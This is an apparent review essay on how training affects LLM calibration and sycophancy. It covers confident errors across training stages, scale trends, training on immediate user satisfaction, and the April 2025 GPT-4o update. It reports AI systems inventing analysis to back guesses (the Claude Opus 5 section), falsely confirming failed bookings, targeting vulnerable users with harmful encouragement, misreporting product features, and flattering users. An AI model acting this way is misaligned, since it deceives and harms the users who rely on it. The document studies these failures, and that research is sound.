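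Researchers can measure a model's confidence by reading the probabilities it assigns to its words, asking it the same question many times to see how often the answers agree, or asking it to state its confidence as a number. Users normally see only what the model writes, so a model with badly calibrated probabilities misleads them only if its wording is overconfident too.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites an early source, OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves. But the harm varies by model and task. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), when GPT-4 gave an answer to a medical exam question a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at similar confidence.

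In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked models each question 50 times, grouped answers with the same meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whatever their size. Many released models were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral 7B, the base and SFT models were better calibrated than the DPO model.

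Their explanation is that pretraining tends to correct mismatches between confidence and accuracy. If a base model is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time, lowering that confidence would improve its predictions of text. SFT uses the same objective. Training on a reward does not, whether the reward comes from human preferences or an automatic check, so the explanation doesn't depend on human raters.

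For example, take a calibrated model that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, on questions where A is right 60% of the time and B the rest. It gets 52% of its answers right (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Rewarding it for right answers, with no human judgement involved, teaches it always to say A. This raises its accuracy to 60%, but its confidence is now 100%, which is 40 points too high.

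### Confident errors after each stage

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to Tülu 3 after each stage of its training. They counted an answer as confident if the model gave its words an average probability of at least 95%. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Number confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
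|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.3% | 63 | 4% |
| SFT | 13.3% | 1.2% | 258 | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 621 | 12% |
| Verifiable rewards | 24.6% | 3.8% | 852 | 13% |

Confident errors became more than 13 times as common, but confident right answers also nearly quadrupled. At the DPO stage, there were about five extra confident right answers for every extra confident error. The last column is a better guide to the harm, because a calibrated model would be wrong on at most 5% of these confident answers.

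Tülu 3's confident errors increased most in number during the preference stage, but this is weak evidence about human approval because a language model judged the preference data. The number kept rising during training with verifiable rewards, as Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation would predict.

Prompt format also affects how often models make confident errors. Huang and colleagues tested released models from three other families with the usual chat format and with a bare question-and-answer prompt. The bare prompt removed between 49% and 85% of the rise in confident errors over the base model. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the rise to changes in the models' weights, but these counts suggest that formatting accounts for about half of it or more.

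### Rewarding honest confidence

The confidence a model states can be more reliable than its probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work that found this in instruction-tuned models, although the stated confidence also tends to be too high.

Developers can train a model to state its confidence accurately. One common method subtracts a penalty equal to the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its average penalty is 0.24 when it states 60% and 0.36 when it states 95%, so overstating its confidence lowers its average reward.

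*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models trained with rewards of this kind still mostly state one of a few high confidence values. Supervised fine-tuning on calibrated examples before this training spread the values out and brought them closer to actual accuracy.

Preference training can also make a model less overconfident if the preferences reward expressing the right amount of confidence. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) used DPO on pairs of responses that made the same claims with different confidence, favouring the response whose confidence better matched the facts. Because the claims were the same, the training couldn't reward the model for choosing easier ones.

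### Confident guesses in Claude Opus 5

Overconfidence persists in much more capable models. Before releasing Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic used other Claude models to review about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of its training. The clearest concerning pattern was confident final answers that the model's private reasoning didn't support, mostly in mathematics.

In one episode, a model had to solve a multiple-choice puzzle about folding a flat pattern into a cube. In its reasoning, it chose B on the grounds that B was the typical answer to such puzzles and it had no clearer picture. Its reply described how the diagonals had to meet along the shared edges and concluded that only one option fitted, although the model had not done that analysis. Someone who read only the reply could not tell that the answer was a guess.

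People who tried the model before release also complained of overconfident claims, often followed by theatrical retractions. On a test of factual knowledge without web access, its accuracy was 11% higher than its predecessor's (Opus 4.8), but its rate of false answers was also 6% higher. But it did better than earlier Claude models on a test of overconfidence that measured whether it checked the documentation before running an unfamiliar command.

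Opus 5 thus became more accurate and also gave more false answers, which is possible because it declined fewer questions. Anthropic's review doesn't trace the confident guesses to human ratings. Rewarding the right letter would be enough to encourage a guess on the cube puzzle, but the invented analysis needs another explanation, such as a reward that also depends on how the reply reads or a habit the model learned elsewhere.

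## Whether larger models are more sycophantic

If feedback training teaches models to please people, more capable models might be better at it. Researchers have said for years that sycophancy grows with scale, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues still wrote in November 2026 that it can worsen with scale. Most of the support for the claim comes from experiments in 2022 and 2023 that asked models for opinions.

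### Agreeing with a user's opinions

Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, had language models write the opinion questions that Yang and colleagues later used. In one, Alice, a language researcher from California, says she disagrees with the claim that most recent work on text generation is on the wrong track, then asks whether the assistant agrees with the claim. Models took the user's side more often as model size increased, up to 52 billion parameters.

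The amount of RLHF made little difference, and models with no RLHF agreed with users about as often. Perez and colleagues found this unsurprising, because internet text contains many conversations between people who share the same views. So the best-known evidence that sycophancy grows with scale is also evidence that feedback training didn't cause the growth.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found the same trend in Google's PaLM models. They used three sets of these questions, on language research, philosophy and politics, and none of the questions has a correct answer. Agreement rose by 19.8% from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 62-billion one, and by a further 10.0% at 540 billion. Instruction tuning, a form of SFT on many kinds of task, raised agreement by 26.0% in the smallest model. That training didn't depend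 on anyone's approval either. In preliminary tests, ChatGPT and Google's Bard showed no significant sycophancy.

Wei, Huang and colleagues saw no clear reason why larger models would agree with users more, but suggested in a footnote that larger models may be better at spotting which option matches the user's view. On the political questions, a model may be told only that the user is liberal, and it then has to work out which answer a liberal would prefer.

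Differences in how well models identify the user's view could explain the whole rise in agreement with model size. Suppose each question has two options, and every model tries to pick the one the user favours 80% of the time and the other one the rest of the time. A small model that can't identify the favoured option will match the user's view 50% of the time. A model that identifies it correctly three times in four will match 65% of the time (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25), and one that always identifies it will match 80% of the time. Agreement rises by 30 points even though all the models try to agree equally often. Asking each model separately which option the user would choose, and counting only the questions where it answers correctly, would remove most of the problem.

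### Base models that didn't agree

The result for base models also did not appear in models from another company, OpenAI. In *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist tested them on the questions about language research. The base models agreed with the user only slightly more often than chance, and the larger ones agreed no more than the smaller ones. The original GPT-3 (davinci) agreed 53.7% of the time. A commenter who worked at OpenAI reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4.

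Two trained assistants, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were sycophantic. An earlier one, text-davinci-001, was much less sycophantic than text-davinci-002, although OpenAI trained both with the same general method.

Perez suggested that the discrepancy might come from how nostalgebraist scored the answers. Perez's team had counted the questions on which the agreeable option was more likely, whereas nostalgebraist had averaged that option's probability. But nostalgebraist got very similar results with the team's method, and restoring the original ending of the prompt also changed little. Another reader asked whether the models without RLHF had received some other assistant training first, and Perez said they hadn't.

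Nobody in that discussion explained the difference. Yang and colleagues later found agreement of about 72% in three open base models on the same family of questions, so the explanation can't be that base models never take the user's side. A base model's training text probably matters, and if so, a size trend in one company's models may not hold for another's.

### Giving up facts and positions

Disagreeing with a user about facts is a different test, because a larger model usually knows more and has more reason to hold its ground. That knowledge didn't help much in an early version of the test, in which Wei, Huang and colleagues gave instruction-tuned PaLM models false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest models rejected nearly all the sums when the user gave no opinion, but models of every size tended to accept them when the user, introduced as a mathematics professor, agreed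 with the sum.

A short round of extra training fixed this in the larger models but not in the smallest. Wei, Huang and colleagues trained the models on simple claims that a user agreed or disagreed with at random, leaving out claims the model couldn't judge correctly on its own. The larger models then rejected the false sums almost every time, whatever the user said. The smallest one accepted all of them, perhaps because it had never been able to reliably tell true claims from false ones.

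In later experiments, larger models usually resist better from the start. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON Bench and used it to test 17 models in conversations with five user messages. In debates, the model must defend an assigned position while the user repeatedly disagrees without offering any argument. In the other conversations, the user relies on a stereotype or a false assumption and keeps defending it. The table shows roughly how many replies, out of a maximum of five, a model gave on average before it failed to hold the right position.

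| Model | Debate | Stereotypes | False assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.93 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 4.90 | 1.32 | 2.35 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2.44 | 0.85 | 1.45 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 4.85 | 1.39 | 1.90 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.16 | 1.99 | 2.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 4.85 | 2.72 | 3.21 |

The debate results overstate the benefit of size. The small Qwen model's score of 0.83 means it often failed in its first reply, before the user had objected, so it was partly failing to follow instructions. Even when it began correctly, it kept its position after the first objection only 15% of the time, compared with 100% for the largest Qwen model. Size helped much less when the model had to notice a false assumption itself, and even the largest Qwen and Llama models typically gave in by the third reply.

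Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 open models on about 42,000 factual questions, adding a right or wrong suggestion from the user, worded in 21 ways. Larger models gave up right answers less often, though most of the improvement came between 1 and 10 billion parameters. If anything, this comparison understates the advantage of larger models, because they answer more hard questions correctly, and models are easier to sway on hard questions. On geography, for example, the models gave up 43% of their right answers to the hardest questions after a wrong suggestion, compared with 11% of their right answers to the easiest.

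When a model's first answer was wrong and the user suggested another wrong one, larger models were no better at finding the right answer. In most model families, though, larger models were more likely to accept a correct suggestion. They therefore seem better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, which is more useful than rejecting all suggestions. But wrong suggestions lowered the accuracy of every model.

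De Marez and colleagues also compared models ranging from 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, and their results make the reason for the improvement clearer. The table shows the typical change, in logarithmic units, from the smallest to the largest model in a family.

| | Lead for the right answer | Effect of the same pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Up 2.88 | Slightly stronger, by 0.85 |
| Released models | Up 7.68 | Weaker, by 1.44 |

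Larger released models therefore gave up fewer right answers, both on questions they had answered firmly and on those they had been less sure of. In base models, how often answers changed showed no reliable trend with size. Released models became harder to sway as they grew, at least when the pressure came before they answered. The opposite would be expected if later training mainly taught models to please and larger models learned this better. These figures don't cover abandoning an answer already given, a separate habit that Yao and colleagues found mostly in later training stages.

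Earlier results conflicted. De Marez and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Anagnostidis and Bulian in which larger Llama 2 assistants were easier to influence with explanations for an answer. Ability may matter here too, since a model has to follow an explanation to be persuaded by it.

### Wrong hints on hard arithmetic

*Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (Chang, 2026) makes the most direct recent claim that stronger models are more sycophantic. Chang took the 100 problems with the longest solutions from a standard school maths benchmark and added to each a wrong answer that the user claimed to have calculated. GPT-3.5 gave the user's answer on none of them, and the much stronger GPT-5.1 gave it on eight. A difference this large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments.

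Chang argues that following a wrong hint requires ability, because the model has to connect its own reasoning plausibly to the user's answer. GPT-3.5 supposedly couldn't do this on hard problems but could on easier ones, where Chang reports that it followed 24–32% of wrong hints. But those figures come from tests using Chang's correction system, in which another model judged GPT-3.5's answers and made it try again. GPT-3.5 followed far more wrong hints without that system.

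| Model and instructions | Hard problems: followed hint | Easier problems: followed hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, answer directly | Not reported | 68% |
| GPT-3.5, reason and check | Not reported | 87% |
| GPT-3.5, put own result above the hint | 0% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.1, put own result above the hint | 8% | 11.4% |

GPT-3.5 therefore received different instructions for the hard and easy problems, so the drop from 68–87% to zero may reflect the instruction to reject a conflicting hint rather than the difficulty of the problems. GPT-5.1 is the only model in the table that was tested on both hard and easy problems with the same instructions, and it followed hints slightly less often on the hard ones.

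The examples don't fit Chang's explanation well either. In the eight failures, GPT-5.1 worked out the right answer, noted that the hint was wrong, and then gave the hint as its final answer without constructing any justification for it. Copying a number takes little ability, as GPT-3.5's results on the easier problems show. The scoring program also extracted a final number from each reply, so it's worth checking whether it ever picked up a hint that the model had mentioned only to reject.

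GPT-5.1 was also right on 76% of the hard problems, compared with 43% for GPT-3.5. A user would have received 24 wrong answers from GPT-5.1, eight of which repeated the user's own mistake, and 57 from GPT-3.5. The experiment shows that a stronger model can repeat a user's mistake where a weaker one makes a different mistake, but not that users are worse off with the stronger model.

### Models released in 2026

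Developers rarely publish the size of commercial models, so its effect is hard to study, but models released close together differ greatly in sycophancy. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave frontier models suggestions that conflicted with their answers to factual questions. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5, from a less capable tier, did so 78% of the time. In half of these cases the model had been wrong and the suggestion was right, so a high rate isn't purely a fault. When the source was described as trustworthy, Opus 5 adopted 27% of suggestions and Sonnet 5 adopted 98%. Much of Opus 5's apparent resistance to sycophancy could therefore be a general tendency to keep its original answers.

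In a related test where every suggestion was wrong, the researchers sometimes told the models that the user would see the answer and sometimes that a private grader would. The models followed the user's mistake about as often in both cases. This is some evidence that they were not deliberately trying to please the user, although a habit learned from training on approval could also persist when the user will not see the answer.

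On matters of preference, the trend depends on how the user asks. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 everyday choices, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed 4 percentage points more often when the user stated that Luna was the better choice and added "right?" than when the user asked a neutral question like "Is Luna the better choice?" The recent GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 points less often. Claude 3 Haiku agreed 7 points more often, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed 39 points less often. Five of the six model families shifted toward agreeing less when the user added "right?"

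But when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before the neutral question, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by an average of 24 points. Newer models seem to resist one way of asking for confirmation while still favouring a preference stated another way. The trend was also weaker when the question named both options, and disappeared when the user asked whether to "go with" one. Parikh can't separate the effect of capability from that of release date. However, the newer models in Claude's smallest tier also resisted "right?", so changes in training may explain more of the trend than size does.

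### Which scale claim survives

In some model families from 2022 and 2023, larger models more often matched the opinions of users who had described themselves. This increase appeared without any feedback training, and some or all of it may reflect a better ability to infer what the user thinks. On questions with a right answer, larger released models are usually less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user pushes back, though all of them can be persuaded to. The evidence therefore doesn't fit the general claim that larger models are more sycophantic.

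Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found no consistent evidence that giving in to users on facts shares a mechanism with overpraising their work or validating their conduct. Improvement in one is therefore a poor guide to the others, and flattery needs to be measured separately. None of the experiments on model size described here tested whether larger models praise bad work more.

Nor did any of them ask people to judge the answers, so they leave open whether a larger model's remaining mistakes are more believable.

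## Experiments that train on users' immediate satisfaction

A customer who asks a shop's chatbot for advice can say immediately whether the conversation seemed helpful, but learns only later whether the product does what the chatbot claimed. If a developer trains on the immediate judgement, training rewards the model for raising customers' expectations, even when the product doesn't meet them. Several groups have run experiments on situations like this, mostly with language models playing the users.

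### Rating advice before and after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion) to advise customers in a simulated online shop. Each customer chooses among three products, needs one particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and usually wants the cheapest product that has it. The chatbot sees the price and eight features of each product, though some entries are unspecified. The customer sees at most the prices.

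A larger model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, played the customer. It talked to two shops' chatbots, decided what to buy, and chose which shop's service it preferred. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons and trained on them in separate runs with PPO and DPO.

They also scored how well each customer did, which they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a product with the feature scores the lowest available price for a product that has it, divided by the price paid. For example, if the customer needs 8K resolution and the two televisions that have it cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

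As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. After PPO training, Llama 2 received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average utility was −0.71, so its customers would have done better to buy nothing. Llama 3 showed the same pattern when it recommended restaurants and online courses.

The reason is easiest to see when no product qualifies.

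| What the chatbot does | What the customer expects | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Admits that nothing qualifies, so the customer leaves | 0 | 0 |
| Claims that the cheapest product qualifies, so the customer buys it | 1 | −1 |

An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects to happen, so the false claim earns more than the admission. The admission earns more if the customer gives the rating after the outcome. Liang and colleagues define the immediate reward as the utility a person expects given their beliefs after the conversation, which the chatbot's words can inflate. They define the later reward as the utility predicted by a model of the world that doesn't take the chatbot's claims as input, so the chatbot's words can raise it only by leading the customer to a better decision.

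Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and could expose people to harm, so the researchers simulated the outcome and showed it to the judge before asking for a preference. Average utility after PPO training was then +0.18. The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate, because its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot said and so don't reward the chatbot for lying. Utility was still +0.12 when the small Llama 2 model simulated the outcomes.

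Training with hindsight discourages only the falsehoods that the outcome exposes. In most of these runs, the customer learned only about the product they had bought. One customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three products had them, one at $770 and the other at $950. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 machine qualified. The customer bought it, for a utility of 0.81, and would have had no reason to complain when it arrived, since it did have adjustable racks.

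### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama 3 on 200 people, one trained with DPO on immediate preferences and the other on preferences given in hindsight. Ten people used each model in each of ten shopping scenarios. Participants questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement and could keep or return it. Everyone then rated the service again.

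| Average result | Trained on immediate preferences | Trained on hindsight preferences |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two models' first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to choose the model trained with hindsight, although its customers fared much better. First ratings were related to true utility for that model, but there was no detectable relationship for the other.

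With about 100 people per model, chance is unlikely to explain the gap of more than one point in the second rating. The results for any single scenario are much less precise, and ten scenarios from one kind of shop are a narrow sample. The experiment also didn't test the model as it was before either kind of training, so it shows that real people were worse off with the first model than with the second, but not that training on immediate preferences lowered utility. The evidence for that comes from the simulated customers.

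### What the model was told and what it claimed

A model might make false claims after training because its information about the facts has become less accurate, or because it has stopped reporting that information. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) re-examined the models from the first project to find out which had happened. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard for its truth.

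The experiment used 1,200 shopping scenarios, with three versions of each. Depending on the version, the chatbot's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, showed that it lacked the feature, or had no entry for it. Another language model then classified what the chatbot told the customer. These are the results for Llama 3.

| Feature in the chatbot's information | Claimed it was present, before training | After | Claim matched the information, before training | After |
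|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 61.9% | 25.8% |

As the model became more pleasing, the share of claims that matched the information fell from 71% to 44%, averaged over the three versions.

Liang and colleagues summarise the link between information and claims with a statistic called Cramér's V. It compares the observed counts with those one would expect if the claims had nothing to do with the information. For a table with three kinds of information and three kinds of claim,

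V = √(χ² ÷ 2n)

where n is the number of replies. To get χ², one takes the gap between the observed and expected count in each cell, squares it, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results. V is 0 if the claims are unrelated to the information and 1 if the information completely determines them.

After training, 83% of the model's replies stated that the feature was present. If its claims had been unrelated to the information it had, that figure would have been 83% in every row. The actual figures were 98%, 85% and 68%, which are fairly close to that. Before training, they were 88%, 21% and 12%, with an average of 40%. V fell from 0.575 before training to 0.269 after.

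The researchers also estimated what the model "believed" by asking it a multiple-choice question and reading the probability of each answer. They calculated how closely its claims to customers followed these probabilities. After training, the correlation weakened considerably, and the model made many more positive claims, even where it gave them a low probability. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model's internal estimates changed less than its tendency to report them.

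It is reasonable to think the model concealed a belief, but training rewarded only its conversations with customers, never its answers to multiple-choice questions. That alone could have made the two kinds of answer differ. Either way, the model still contained the right information, and a developer could retrieve it by asking a different question.

Besides false claims, the researchers looked for paltering, which means saying true things that mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Before training, replies with paltering were associated with a utility 0.49 lower than replies without it, holding other kinds of misleading language constant. After training, the difference was 0.89. These figures are less reliable than the counts of false claims because a language model labelled the replies, and people given the same task agreed with one another only slightly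 more than chance would predict.

### Harm to a small minority

A shop's chatbot can mislead all its customers in the same way, because none of them can see the facts. But people asking for personal advice differ in what they reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when only a few users reward harmful replies.

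Researchers trained a safety-trained version of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, like those ChatGPT users can give. In one setting, a booking system failed without the user seeing it. Admitting the failure tended to earn a thumbs-down, and the model learned to say the booking had gone through. In another, users talked about their personal problems. Some wanted encouragement for something that would hurt them, and the model learned to give it.

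The researchers then changed the second setting so that only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from background information and gave them harmful replies, but still responded appropriately to the other 98%.

The majority's good judgement doesn't protect the minority. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and approve only harmful replies, while the rest approve only appropriate ones. A model that always replies appropriately gets 98% approval, and one that always replies harmfully gets 2%. A model that can tell the two groups apart and gives each the replies it approves gets 100%. This is only two points better overall than always replying appropriately, but it raises approval among susceptible users from zero to 100%.

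Targeting also makes the problem hard to detect. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original. Adding general safety data didn't remove the behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

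Williams and colleagues point out that a model is less able to target annotators than users, because it usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. It can learn only what works on annotators in general. The main exception is when annotators talk to the model directly and reveal something about themselves.

### How far simulated users resemble real ones

Each of these experiments assumes part of what we want to find out. In Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, the chatbot is the customer's only source of information, and nothing that happens after the sale affects the reward. In a real shop, customers can read reviews, and the developer would learn about some bad purchases from returned goods without extra effort. Williams and colleagues decided in advance that some users reward harmful replies. They accept that their simulated ratings don't represent users in general,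 but consider them plausible for some small groups of users. Real users who reward harm might be too few, or rate too erratically, for a model to learn the pattern.

The simulated shoppers at least behaved much like real ones. In a separate check on ten scenarios, Liang and colleagues had 30 people per scenario compare two chatbots. In all ten, the majority preferred the same chatbot as the simulated customer, and people's purchases matched the simulated ones 95% of the time. Ten scenarios are too few to rule out a fair amount of disagreement, since a judge that agreed with the majority only three-quarters of the time would still agree in all ten scenarios about 6% of the time.

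El and Zou (2025) found a similar pattern in *Moloch's Bargain*, where they optimised models to win over simulated buyers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. These increases appeared even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. They are relative increases, which can look dramatic if the behaviour was rare to begin with.

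Training on real users' reactions has produced milder results. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes models trained to earn "Love" reactions and then tested on users of a live product. A moderate version received 9.7% more of these reactions than the original model, and a more aggressive one received 28% more. The training seemed mainly to change the model's personality, but the aggressive version began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people often send a heart when they say goodbye. Because Love reactions measure whether users were pleased, the increases don't show whether the answers got better or worse.

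### What real people reward

The simulations also assume that people give higher ratings to replies that mislead them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides good support for this in personal advice. It reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being someone whom readers of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't.

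Participants rated the agreeing replies 9–15% higher in quality. Where the researchers compared agreeing and critical chatbots directly, people also trusted the agreeing one more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Yet agreement seems to have served them badly, since after the live chat, those who had talked to the agreeing chatbot felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those with the critical one. These differences were larger in the imagined disputes, at 43–62% and 21–28% respectively.

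People rated a reply lower when told it came from an AI, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much. Many participants also described the chatbot that agreed with them as objective, fair or honest, so asking users to rate honesty instead of satisfaction might not change the training feedback much.

Cheng and colleagues argue that optimising for such ratings has probably already made models more sycophantic, but they didn't train a model on the ratings they collected. They also compared endorsement only with disapproval, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't separate a liking for agreement from a dislike of criticism. Quarrels between friends also have no agreed right answer to check replies against, especially when the chatbot hears only one side. The experiments show that people reward replies that make them surer of themselves,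 which is similar to rewarding convincing errors but not the same. Annotators comparing replies for training usually show a weaker preference for agreement, perhaps partly because they have less at stake than someone who has just described their own quarrel.

### Warmth without any ratings

All the experiments so far in this section used a reward for pleasing people. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) obtained some of the same effects without one in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and asked GPT-4o to make them warmer in tone without changing the meaning or the facts. They then used SFT to train five models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

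On factual and medical questions, the warmer models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief and 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. On tests of general knowledge and school maths, all but the smallest model did about as well as before, so most of them hadn't simply become less capable.

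Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models' error rates stayed about the same or fell, so fine-tuning alone didn't cause the rise in errors. Shorter replies also explained little of the difference. The rewriting could have introduced errors, and the researchers compared only a sample of 50 rewritten messages with the originals. But errors in the training text wouldn't easily explain why the models did worst with sad or mistaken users.

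So a developer who only wanted a friendlier tone could produce a sycophantic model through SFT, which means sycophancy alone doesn't prove that a model was trained on approval. The result also suggests that ratings could cause errors indirectly. Even if raters never preferred a false statement to a true one, they might prefer a friendly reply to a curt one. Training on their ratings would then make the model warmer, and the warmth could bring errors and agreement that nobody rewarded. Teaching raters to spot factual mistakes wouldn't prevent this.

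It is unclear why warmth and error are linked. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn the link from human conversation, where people soften hard truths to be kind, or from earlier preference training in which raters chose warmth over correctness. All five models had already been trained as assistants, so the experiment can't rule out the second explanation. Instructing three of the original models to be warm also tended to lower their accuracy, though the drop was smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning, which suggests that the link existed before the fine-tuning.

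Researchers could use open models with published checkpoints to test whether the link between warmth and lower accuracy comes from ordinary text or from raters. They could give the same warm fine-tuning to a base model and to its checkpoints from before and after the preference stage, with cold fine-tuning as a control each time. If warm fine-tuning reduced the base model's accuracy as much as the others', the link probably came from ordinary text. If it reduced accuracy only in models that had been through a preference stage based on people's choices, raters would be the likelier source.

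## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o trained partly on users' ratings, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people. GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The experiments with simulated users had to assume that some people reward flattery, but the ratings used for this update came from people using ChatGPT. The update was not a controlled experiment, and much of what is known about it comes from OpenAI.

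The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that week and a longer post on 2 May.

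The system prompt may have been part of the problem as well as the first fix. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on the Monday that the update had launched with a system prompt that had "unintended behavior effects" (VentureBeat, 2025). OpenAI did not list this as a cause in either of its posts. If McLaughlin was right, some of the flattery came from the system prompt rather than from training.

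### What the model told people

One user described a plan to sell "shit on a stick" as a gag gift. ChatGPT called the idea genius, suggested investing $30,000 in it and, according to VentureBeat, described it as "viral gold". Another user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user "for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully", according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

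Users chose which replies to publish, and some users were joking or testing the model. The examples therefore show how extreme the model's replies could be, but not how common such replies were, and OpenAI published no figures on this. OpenAI wrote that, besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

### How several changes could combine

In its first post, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. In the second, it explained that for each update it tests many small changes to training separately, then combines them in one model. This update included changes to how the model used feedback from users, memory of a user's earlier conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which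 had been holding sycophancy in check".

Changes that each look harmless could together have this effect. For example, suppose the old reward scored a candid reply 0.5 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduced that lead by 0.2. The last column uses Shapira and colleagues' formula, with β = 10, for a model that initially flatters half the time.

| Changes included | Candid reply's lead | Flattering replies after training |
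|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.7% |
| Any one | 0.3 | 5% |
| Any two | 0.1 | 27% |
| All three | −0.1 | 73% |

In this example, a developer who tested each change alone would see flattery in 5% of replies and might well accept that. The cause would also be hard to identify afterwards, because removing any one of the three changes cuts flattery from 73% to 27%, so whichever one the developer removed would seem to be the cause.

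To isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings, OpenAI would need to retrain the model with some changes left out, which is called an ablation. The update included more than three changes, which can be combined in at least 16 ways. OpenAI has published no such comparison, and it called its explanation an "early assessment".

It is also uncertain whether memory contributed. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that a short profile of the user raises unwarranted agreement, which makes memory a plausible contributor, particularly if feedback from the same users also rewarded agreement.

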